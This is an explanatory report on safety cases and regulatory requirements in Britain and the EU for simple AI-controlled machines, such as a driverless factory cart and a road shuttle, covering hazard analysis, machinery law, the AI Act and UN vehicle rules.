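# Safety cases for simple AI-based autonomous machines and vehicles: what regulators expect and how to meet it

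## What a simple AI-based autonomous system is and what a safety case does

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Engineers now also write them for machines that steer themselves with artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless factory carts. The maker or user of such a cart has to show a safety regulator that people can work safely near it. The older ways of showing safety have to be adapted because part of the cart's behaviour is learned from data rather than specified line by line.

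British industry already uses machines of this kind. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, collected 247 industrial uses of AI across 14 sectors, including autonomous vehicles and robots. The examples came from HSE staff and an open survey run mainly on LinkedIn, so they show that these uses exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

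### A working definition, and one vehicle

*Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems*, from RAIN, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, describes autonomous systems as those whose software decides what to do without needing a human in control. As a working definition, a *simple* AI-based autonomous system is a single machine or vehicle that uses narrow trained models to do a bounded task in a bounded place, and that can usually be made safe by stopping it. "Narrow" means that developers trained the model for one purpose, such as finding people in camera images. This excludes the models behind chatbots, which developers build without a particular use in mind.

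The definition has no legal standing. Article 3 of the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains 38 definitions but doesn't define "simple" or "autonomous system". Writing in 2022 for KAN, a German body that brings workplace safety concerns into standards work, Fraunhofer engineers Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs complained that years of debate had produced no consensus even on what an "AI system" is.

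Robotaxis and two-legged robots both fall outside the definition. A robotaxi drives on open streets, in all weathers, among strangers, and stopping in a live traffic lane can create a new danger. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites as notable failures the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 and Cruise's suspended service in San Francisco in 2023. A two-legged robot does not qualify even if it does a single task in a single room, because it falls over when its power is cut, perhaps onto the person the stop should have protected. It needs working software to stop safely, whereas a wheeled cart needs only brakes. Even a cart is only "usually" safe to stop, since a sudden stop can throw off a load and a stationary vehicle can block a fire exit.

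The running example is such a cart, an automated guided vehicle (AGV). *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a conference paper by a scientist in HSE's Science Division, describes it as a small flatbed working inside a manufacturing cell. It picks up raw materials, takes them to the right processing machine, then collects the finished parts and carries them to the next station. It finds its way across a constantly changing floor with cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, rather than following guide wires or magnetic tracks. It has to avoid people, other AGVs, pallets and moving equipment. An AI "black box" controls all steering and speed.

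Chambers's presentation carries a notice that the work does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. The worksheets are "conceptual", the analysis excludes hardware faults, and Chambers gives no weight, top speed or stopping distance for the AGV. The AGV is useful as a worked example, but it has no accident record that anyone could check.

### Hazard, risk and how reliable a stop must be

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the AGV moving towards a person. Risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, combined with the severity of that harm. A statement of risk needs both, for example "about once in so many years the AGV will break someone's leg" rather than "the AGV might hit someone", which only describes a hazard.

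A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately increase risk. The European Union's legal definition describes it as serving a protective measure that removes or reduces a risk, where failure of the function could increase that risk. Stopping when a person is in the way is a safety function of the AGV, but choosing the shortest route to the next machine is not, because a bad choice only wastes time.

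Engineers grade how reliably a safety function must work. For machinery, they commonly use two scales, the safety integrity level (SIL) from the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, and the performance level (PL) from ISO 13849-1. Both are based on the average probability that the function fails dangerously in any hour of use. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, compares the two scales in its guide to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1.

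| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | none |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 |

A hundred AGVs running continuously operate for a total of 876,000 hours a year. If their stopping function meets PL d, the fleet should have fewer than one dangerous failure of that function a year. Such a failure injures someone only if they are in the way at the time.

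The level a function needs depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, such as death or a lost limb, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could still get out of the way. For the AGV, the answer to the first two is probably yes, since a loaded vehicle can crush a person and people share the floor with it all shift. Whether they could get out of the way depends heavily on speed, which is one reason a safety case is much easier to make for a slow vehicle.

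The hourly figures cover random hardware failures, such as a stuck relay or a burnt-out sensor. IFA separates these from systematic faults, which have been in the system since its design, and notes that software accounts for a large proportion of them. Designers counter systematic faults with prescribed development and checking methods, which are stricter at higher levels. A developer therefore normally justifies the software's level by following a strict enough process, without measuring a failure rate for the code. This approach is harder to apply to a learned component.

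### How safe is safe enough in Britain

The duty under British law is to reduce risk at work so far as is reasonably practicable, and there is no general figure for acceptable risk. Risk specialists say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which HSE treats as equivalent. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it fails a normal cost-benefit analysis. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

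A laser scanner that stops the AGV costs little compared with the severity of a crushed leg, so an owner who left it off would struggle to justify the saving. Whether to rebuild the factory so that people and vehicles never share a floor is harder to decide, and the answer could differ between two sites with the same vehicle.

HSE inspectors usually compare the owner's precautions with recognised good practice rather than doing calculations. An owner who prefers a different precaution has to show that it works at least as well. A more expensive system does not become the legal minimum just because a few firms have bought it. If a new technology has no established good practice of its own, the owner follows whatever existing good practice applies, looks for further ways to reduce the risk, and adopts them unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. AI controllers are largely in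 this position. In its 2026 statement on AI, HSE looks forward to a time when AI risk "is no longer novel".

### Why a learned component differs from written software

Suppose the AGV had one written rule, to cut the drive if the scanner reports an object within two metres. An engineer can read that rule, list its inputs and test it just inside and just outside the limit. A camera-based person detector contains no comparable rule for what a person is. Its developers collect images, label the people in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. Whether "person" includes someone crouching behind a pallet in dark overalls depends on the images, and quite possibly nobody wrote the answer down. The specification may require the model to detect all personnel, but if dark clothing hardly appears in the training data, the model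 has not learned to do so.

Chambers lists almost exactly this fault for the AGV: it detects dark-coloured objects less well because the training data lacked variety. A programmer reviewing the code would find nothing to correct, since the program runs as intended. The remedy is to retrain on different data or add a second sensor that is unaffected by colour. The fault most resembles a systematic fault rather than a random hardware failure, because the camera works and similar scenes tend to produce similar misses. However, the usual defences against systematic software faults assume that one person wrote the logic and another can inspect it.

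Accuracy also depends on the operating conditions, which are the places, speeds, lighting, people and objects the system was designed for. In another of Chambers's examples, glare causes the AGV to mistake a reflective floor for open space. If a detector found 99 per cent of people in tests on a matt floor, those tests support that figure only for matt floors. Accuracy can also fall below the tested figure over time, which engineers call drift, because the factory changes its lamps or uniforms or a lens ages.

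Chambers argues that traditional hazard analysis, designed for deterministic systems, fails to capture such problems, but adapts the traditional methods instead of discarding them. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York reach much the same position, that existing safety processes still apply but need additions where machine learning handles perception and decisions. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) provides one such addition, a version of an established hazard analysis that covers both the effects of the surroundings and the ways a trained model can fail. This conservative view seems right for a slow cart in a known building, where people get hurt in familiar ways and only one of the causes is new.

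### What a safety case does

A safety case has three elements: a claim about safety, an argument for the claim, and evidence on which the argument rests. In their article for KAN, where they use the broader term "assurance case", Adler and Kläs illustrate the structure with an electrical product. The product is safe if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Each premise becomes a claim that needs its own support, until the chain ends in a document or a test result. For the AGV, a very small piece of a safety case might run:

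- Claim: in this manufacturing cell, the AGV stops before it hits a person who steps into its path.
- Argument: a laser scanner that works independently of the AI controller detects the person and cuts the drive, at a distance greater than the loaded AGV needs to stop.
- Evidence: the scanner's certificate, and braking tests at top speed with the heaviest permitted load on the cell's own floor.

A regulator can challenge every claim in this argument, for example by asking whether the scanner would detect someone lying down or an arm reaching in above its beam, or whether oil ever gets on the floor. The author answers with further claims and evidence, or records an assumption, such as a dry floor, that the site must then keep true. This safety case is relatively easy to make because the argument holds even if the AI controller fails completely. If the camera has to find people whom the scanner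 would miss, the argument must also cover the training data, and the evidence becomes much harder to produce.

A risk assessment comes before the safety case. For machinery, HSE's *Risk assessment* describes it as identifying hazards and evaluating risks in order to choose suitable safety measures. It produces a list of measures and the risk that remains. The safety case adds an argument that those measures will work on this machine in this building, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A list of standards the machine complies with may be excellent evidence, and British inspectors will look for it as a sign of good practice. But it doesn't show that those standards cover the hazard in question, so a vehicle could meet every standard on its list and still fail to detect people in dark overalls.

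The oil, nuclear and rail industries were the first to adopt safety cases, and they did so after disasters. Inquiries in these industries found that complying with standards was not enough on its own, according to *A proactive approach to safety management*, a summary for hospitals by the Health Foundation, a British charity. The nuclear industry came first, in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the railways followed after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash of the late 1980s. Offshore, the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations followed in 1992. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run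 an offshore installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

These regimes set goals and leave the means to the operator, who knows the plant best. Peter Wilkinson, an Australian offshore safety official, thought that most of the benefit came from having to prepare the case at all. His *Safety Cases* (2002) describes an operator that, while writing its case, found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. The nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still worries about cases that serve no such purpose. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (June 2026) announced slimmer guidance to help make safety cases practical, operational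 documents again. Firm proof that safety cases reduce accidents is scarce. HSE's 1995 evaluation reported substantially lower risk offshore, at a cost to industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, but HSE acknowledged that other changes after Piper Alpha also contributed. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, accept that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible.

A factory cart faces no such requirement. For uses of AI that affect safety at work, HSE states that the law requires a risk assessment and controls that reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Its statement does not mention a safety case. Adler and Kläs recommend safety cases because they suit technology that does not yet have enough experience in safety-critical use, and this is true of the AGV.

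## Finding out what machinery regulators require

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places general safety duties on the maker that sells a factory cart, the integrator that installs it and links it to other equipment, and the employer whose staff work beside it. The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 (SMSR) add more detailed duties for whoever supplies the cart, and the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 (PUWER) do the same for the employer who uses it. The new European Union (EU) Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and will also affect carts sold in Britain.

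### The general duty in Britain

Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires employers to protect their employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 extends the duty to other people, such as contractors and visiting drivers. Section 6 requires designers, makers, importers and suppliers of equipment for use at work to ensure, to the same standard, that it is safe by design, to test it, and to pass on the information that users need. Installers must not install it in a way that makes it unsafe.

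Section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof. If HSE prosecutes the AGV's owner after an accident, the owner has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. That will be difficult if the owner never wrote down why it decided against a second sensor.

The Act sets objectives and leaves the method to the duty holder. HSE concludes in its 2026 statement that the law therefore applies to any technology, including AI. HSE expects a risk assessment for AI, which should also address cyber security threats. For the AGV, the assessment should include the possibility that an intruder on the factory's wireless network could cause a collision by changing the vehicle's map or speed limit. HSE enforces the law in factories and is also the market surveillance authority for workplace machinery, so after an accident it can question both the employer and the maker.

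The statement does not indicate how much evidence would be enough for a trained model. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It is also writing guidance with industry on collaborative robots, which work next to people. HSE's chief scientific adviser, Andrew Curran, says in *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (2026) that the law is no barrier to adopting such robots but that fear of non-compliance holds firms back. The fear is understandable, because a law that sets only goals permits an AI controller but leaves the owner to work out what would satisfy an inspector.

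### Supplying the machine in Britain

Under the UK Government's *Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008*, nobody may place a machine on the market or put it into service unless it is safe. The duty falls on the "responsible person", normally the manufacturer. Before selling the AGV, the maker must:

- meet the essential health and safety requirements that apply to it;
- compile a technical file and supply instructions for safe operation;
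- carry out the correct conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets those requirements;
- draw up a declaration of conformity and mark the machine.

The maker must also do or commission the research and tests needed to find out whether the machine can be put into service safely. The regulations do not set a number of tests, so the maker of an AGV that relies on a person detector has to decide how many people to test it with, in what clothing and under what lighting.

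The British government formally recognises some standards, called designated standards, as a way to show that a machine complies with the law. If a maker follows one, the law presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. For anything the standard does not cover, such as training data, the maker has to show compliance in some other way.

For most machines, the maker performs the conformity assessment alone. Stricter rules apply to a list of higher-risk categories, which includes protective devices that detect people. The maker of such a device can rely on its own checks only if it follows designated standards that cover every applicable requirement. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the design or approve the maker's full quality system. A person detector sold separately is on the list, although the AGV as a whole is not.

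SMSR's requirements come from a 2006 EU directive. Its drafters assumed that every mobile machine had a driver or operator, either on board, walking alongside or using a remote control, and wrote no requirements for machines without one. The maker of a driverless cart therefore has to base its safety argument on the general requirements, such as those on control systems.

An integrator can become a manufacturer by arranging and controlling an AGV, a conveyor and processing machines so that they work as an integral whole. Supply law treats that assembly as a single machine, and somebody has to assess it and declare that it conforms. An employer that builds a cart for its own factory also has the manufacturer's duties. The contract should settle who takes the manufacturer's role, because parts of the assessment are easily missed. For example, the AGV's maker may have tested its detector in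 an empty hall, while the integrator assumes that the test also covers a cell full of reflective machine guards.

### What changes in January 2027

The UK Government's *Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026) amends British supply law so that makers can follow the EU's new rules as an alternative to the British ones. From 20 January 2027, a machine that meets the EU Regulation and carries the EU's CE marking will satisfy the main British supply duties. The maker must keep the technical documentation and declaration available in English for at least ten years.

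The recognition has an exception that could affect the maker of a person detector. EU law lets makers of products in some higher-risk categories assess those products themselves if they follow a suitable European standard. To sell in Britain, they will still need an outside assessor if Britain has no designated standard covering all the applicable requirements.

According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026), ministers acted partly because Britain would otherwise have stopped accepting products that met the new EU rules. They also intend to add similar requirements to SMSR itself when parliamentary time allows. The UK Government's *Government response to the call for evidence on machinery safety legislation* (2026) reports that 43 of 48 respondents favoured following the EU's approach. Some respondents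 wanted compulsory outside assessment for high-risk products, while others warned about its cost and a shortage of assessors. In Northern Ireland, the EU Regulation will apply directly.

### Using the machine in Britain

PUWER applies once the cart is in use at work, and its duties fall mainly on the employer. The employer must ensure the cart is suitable for the place and purpose, maintain it, inspect it where safety depends on the installation, and train the people who use it. The employer must also check that the cart met the supply rules that applied. A marking on the chassis does not prove that the cart suits a particular building.

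Regulation 18 is the most relevant to AI. The employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that control systems are safe, and must choose them allowing for the failures, faults and constraints expected in the planned circumstances of use. Chambers's examples of glare from a shiny floor and poor detection of dark clothing are such constraints. An employer whose night shift wears navy overalls should therefore ask the maker how well the detector finds people in dark clothing, and keep a record of the answer.

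Regulation 28 requires self-propelled equipment to have a means of braking and stopping and, where needed for safety, a backup that works if the main brake fails. It also requires aids to vision where the driver cannot see well enough, which has no obvious application to a driverless cart. As with SMSR, the employer has to rely on the more general duties.

The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require employers to assess risk. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", and an employer with five or more employees must record its significant findings. The employer must review the assessment when there is reason to think it is no longer valid. For the AGV, the assessment should cover what the maker could not have known, such as where people take short cuts, how often pallets block the camera's view and who may restart the cart after a stop.

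### The EU's requirements for control systems and driverless machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive and applies directly in every member state. It covers the AGV but excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's road-vehicle approval law. Annex III lists its essential health and safety requirements, which are mandatory. However, if current technology cannot achieve an objective, the maker must come as close to it as possible.

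Section 1.2.1 sets requirements for all control systems, with or without AI. Hardware faults, logic faults and foreseeable human error must not lead to a hazardous situation. The system must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to cause such a situation. The maker sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

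Further requirements apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The AGV's maker must define the manufacturing cell as a boundary and show that the learned controller cannot drive the AGV out of it. This would be much easier to defend with a separate device that cuts the drive at the boundary than with a claim that the controller has learned to stay inside.

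Annex III also requires two kinds of log:

- All control systems must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. These records cover five years from the upload.
- For self-evolving systems, software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year after collection.

Both logs are only for demonstrating conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The annex does not specify what data to record about a decision. For the AGV, a useful record would probably contain the time, the speed, the detector's output and whether the cart braked. Without the detector's output, an investigator could not tell whether the camera missed a person or detected them too late.

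Requirements for autonomous mobile machinery fill the gap that the 2006 drafters left. The machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people and other obstacles nearby, or both. The AGV shares its floor with people, so its maker will normally have to choose detection. The annex does not require the detector to use AI, and an ordinary safety laser scanner can be sufficient.

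Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The control system must still perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order, so the AGV's maker cannot rely on a remote supervisor to stop the vehicle when someone is in the aisle.

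### The technical file and the presumption of conformity

The maker has to explain all this in the technical documentation described in Annex IV (the technical file). The file contains the risk assessment, the essential requirements that apply, the protective measures taken for each, any remaining risks, the standards used and the test results. For autonomous or sensor-fed machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, it also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes used. The maker of the AGV would disclose here that its training images contained few people in dark clothing.

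Authorities may also ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. This will probably be less useful for a learned component. The European Union defines source code as software written in a human-readable programming language, which does not describe the numbers inside a trained model. The account of the training data and tests will usually be more informative.

As in Britain, if an AGV complies with a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements, and following the standards is voluntary.

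Progress on AI standards for machinery has been slow. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records that the Commission's request for new standards covers AI-powered safety features and set a deadline of January 2026 for the most urgent work. At that meeting, in April 2025, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI and suggested that few machines yet used AI for safety. A 2024 copyright ruling by the EU's Court of Justice was also delaying the citation of standards shared with international bodies, and most general machinery safety standards are shared in this way.

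### When an outside body must assess the machine

Under the Machinery Regulation, Annex I determines who must assess a product. If the annex does not list the product, its maker assesses it. The maker may also assess a product listed in Part B, but only if it follows harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that are specific to the product's category and cover all the relevant requirements. A product listed in Part A always needs a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved.

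The notified body can examine the design of one type of machine, leaving the maker to check that production matches it; it can approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system; or it can verify each machine individually. Individual verification suits a one-off cart better than a production run of hundreds.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists the six categories in Part A. Four are traditional products such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems that a maker builds into its own machine. For built-in systems, the compulsory assessment applies only to the systems themselves. If the AGV's built-in detector falls into this category, the notified body assesses the detector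 and the maker can still assess the wheels, brakes and load platform.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most industrial models stop learning when development ends, and their makers install the same fixed model in every machine. Whether Part A covers such a model is disputed, and the answer affects far more products than the few whose models keep learning in use.

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock et al., 2025) interprets the phrase to mean that Part A covers only systems that develop or learn further after reaching the market or entering service. On this reading, a trained model that no longer learns falls outside Part A. Wolny, Vock and their colleagues work at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, its network regulator and a Fraunhofer research institute.

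The testing company Intertek takes the opposite view. In its *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), Pierrick Balaire argues that the rule concerns what a system can do rather than when it learned. A frozen neural network can respond to patterns that were absent from its training data, and its behaviour came from an adaptive process rather than from written rules. On this reading, almost every safety function that uses machine learning needs a notified body. Balaire refers to research and expert interpretations but cites no ruling or official document, and Intertek sells assessment services.

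The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen model does not evolve, and if every trained model counted, the phrase "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life, a requirement that makes most sense for a machine that changes after sale.

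The purpose of Part A gives the broad reading some support. The European Union reserves Part A for products with a serious inherent risk that meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. A frozen person detector could meet both requirements. A detector can miss somebody in dark overalls whether or not it is still learning, and freezing the model means it will keep making the same mistake. The Commission has the power to add frozen models to the list, and this is a good reason to do so, but it is a weaker reason to conclude that the present wording already includes them.

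The Commission's official guide to the Regulation has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group had endorsed four chapters by 5 November 2026, on cyber security and control systems; seating; vibration; and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. Even a clear answer in the guide would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the Commission told industry representatives in 2025.

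The dispute matters less for a detector sold as a separate product, because Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Wolny and colleagues point out that such a device may need a notified body even if its model is frozen, because there may be no suitable harmonised standard. The chair of a European standards committee asked the European Commission whether makers would be exempt if standards arrived late, and the Commission answered that the law did not allow it.

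On the narrow reading, if the AGV's maker instead trains a detector and builds it into its own cart, the maker could probably do its own assessment of the frozen detector. The legal definition of a safety component covers only parts sold independently, and Part B has no separate entry for built-in detectors. However, Wolny and colleagues think that the Part B requirement may extend to machines that contain such devices. The table shows how the two readings would affect four versions of the AGV.

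| How the AGV detects people | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional laser scanner stops the cart, and AI only steers | Maker assesses the cart | Maker assesses the cart |
| Bought-in camera detector with a frozen model | Detector needs a notified body unless specific standards cover it fully | Detector always needs a notified body |
| Maker's own built-in detector with a frozen model | Maker can probably assess it | Notified body assesses the detector |
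| Detector that keeps learning in use | Notified body assesses the detector | Notified body assesses the detector |

The first row applies only if the cart's maker does not rely on the AI controller to keep people safe. If the maker counts the AI's ability to steer round people as a protective measure in the risk assessment, that ability becomes a safety function, and the cart belongs in one of the other rows. The laser scanner also needs its own conformity assessment, which is its manufacturer's responsibility.

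The same dispute affects the one-year log of safety decisions, which Annex III requires only for self-evolving systems. A maker that accepts the narrow reading could lawfully omit the log for a frozen detector, but it would save little and lose the best record of what the detector did before an accident. A cautious maker should consult a notified body early about the assessment, because a national authority may prefer the broad reading, and adding evidence about training data later is likely to cost more than collecting it during development.

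### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and if machinery law requires a third-party assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws this test covers. For laws in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. For laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the rest apply to makers only through the product law itself.

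Machinery began in Section A. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B with effect from 27 July 2026. In exchange, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management and the quality of training data;
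- technical documentation, logs and information for users;
- human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security;
- the maker's quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

The AI Act's rule on training data could make the greatest difference to the AGV. It requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A maker that trained its detector almost entirely on people in bright clothing would struggle to comply if the customer's staff wear navy. Until the Commission acts, the Machinery Regulation contains no equally direct requirement for training data. The maker must still prevent the hazard and, where appropriate, describe its data in the technical file.

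In the meantime, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards. A machine that complies with them will be presumed to meet the new AI requirements of Annex III. Those standards are late too, which was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties. They also may not help a Part B detector avoid a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards specific to the product category, and general AI standards do not appear to qualify.

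Officials expect the high-risk rules to affect few machines at first. According to a UK Government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, AI used only for performance, convenience or automation is not a safety function. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Software that chooses the AGV's quickest route should therefore not count as a safety component, but a camera system that stops the AGV does.

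The sources disagree about whether a person detector is high-risk if its maker follows a harmonised standard and so avoids assessment by a notified body. Wolny and colleagues believed in 2025 that it would not be. The UK Government's memorandum of August 2026 states that the high-risk category includes products whose makers can opt out of third-party assessment in this way. The memorandum is more recent but does not bind EU authorities, and a maker who plans on the detector falling outside the category takes a risk.

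### The arguments over moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

Supporters of the change wanted to spare makers from having to follow two overlapping laws. Businesses at meetings in Belfast complained about how complex it was to comply with both, and the Department for the Economy reports that industry received the change well. Makers should now be able to prepare one set of tests and documents for a single conformity assessment. Where machinery law already deals with a risk, the Commission may not need to repeat the equivalent AI Act requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) lists avoiding overlapping rules for machinery among the aims of the package, which passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package included many other changes, so the vote does not measure support for this one.

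The evidence that duplication was a serious problem is weaker than the vote suggests. Recital 37 of the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and recital 42 says only that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". The Commission's original proposal did not include the amendments to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission did no separate impact assessment, although it published supporting analysis. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the change will save the maker of a machine such as the AGV.

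For workers, the main objection is that protections already in law now depend on rules the Commission has yet to write. The change does not itself lengthen the wait, because legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products to the same date in August 2028. However, the Commission must decide how strictly to "reflect" each requirement. The list of provisions to carry across also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. Older EU workplace law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, so the loss is only partial, but it matters because people who work near the AGV may be the first to notice that it fails to detect them.

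Neither the AI Act nor the Omnibus applies in Great Britain. The UK Government says it will consider AI requirements when it updates SMSR. A maker that sells in both markets will probably design for the EU rules, as British officials expect most of the sector to do.

### The documents that the law requires instead of a safety case

None of these laws requires a safety case for a simple machine. They require the following documents.

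| Who | Great Britain | European Union from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, or integrator acting as maker | Technical file, instructions, declaration of conformity | Technical file, instructions, EU declaration of conformity |
| Maker of a product that needs outside assessment | Type-examination certificate or approval of the quality system | Notified body's certificate or approval |
| Supplier of a partly completed machine | Technical documentation, assembly instructions, declaration of incorporation | Technical documentation, assembly instructions, EU declaration of incorporation |
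| Employer | Risk assessment, with significant findings in writing if there are five or more employees | Risk assessment under national workplace law |

A declaration of incorporation accompanies equipment that cannot yet perform a specific task, such as a drive platform sold without its controller. Whoever completes the machine takes on the maker's duties. The employer's documents are separate from the maker's because the EU regulates the use of work equipment through directives that each member state puts into its own law.

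Wolny and colleagues report that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing, and they found no detailed published example for AI in a machine. They still recommend safety cases because neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why meeting its requirements should make a product safe, and they think a structured argument can supply that reasoning. They warn that a notified body may not accept a safety case even if it follows the available guidance.

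A technical file can contain much of the same evidence as a safety case. It may list the requirement to detect people, name the camera as the protective measure and attach a report that the detector found 99 per cent of the people in a test. However, the law does not clearly require an argument that 99 per cent is enough for this cart, at this speed, among these workers. The maker can put that argument in the risk assessment section of the file, and the employer can use it to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

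## Finding out what vehicle regulators require

Suppose the factory's owner wants the AGV to carry parts to a second building along a public road. Inside the factory, the maker could normally assess the AGV without a third party and keep the technical file in case an authority asked for it. Most vehicle regulators require their approval before anyone uses an automated vehicle on the road. Several also require the maker to submit the safety argument, which machinery law does not clearly require.

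An employer can mark walkways on a factory floor, choose the lighting and train everyone who works there, but nobody has that control over a road, where the vehicle meets children, cyclists and drivers who know nothing about it. Stopping also gives less protection in live traffic.

This section uses a driverless shuttle as its example because the AGV, a flatbed built for indoor use, would be a poor candidate for road approval. The shuttle carries 12 passengers at up to 20 mph on a fixed route between a railway station and a hospital. Like the AGV, it does a bounded task with narrow trained models, including one that detects people.

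### The UN rules agreed in 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated operating conditions. The rules cover systems that can hand control back to a human driver and systems with no driver. They exclude driver assistance such as lane keeping.

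The forum voted on the same requirements twice because two treaties govern international vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, so a maker whose shuttle gains approval in one member country can sell it in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It is a template that each country has to turn into its own law. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the vote on the UN Regulation, which was unanimous, and 13 countries supported the Global Technical Regulation.

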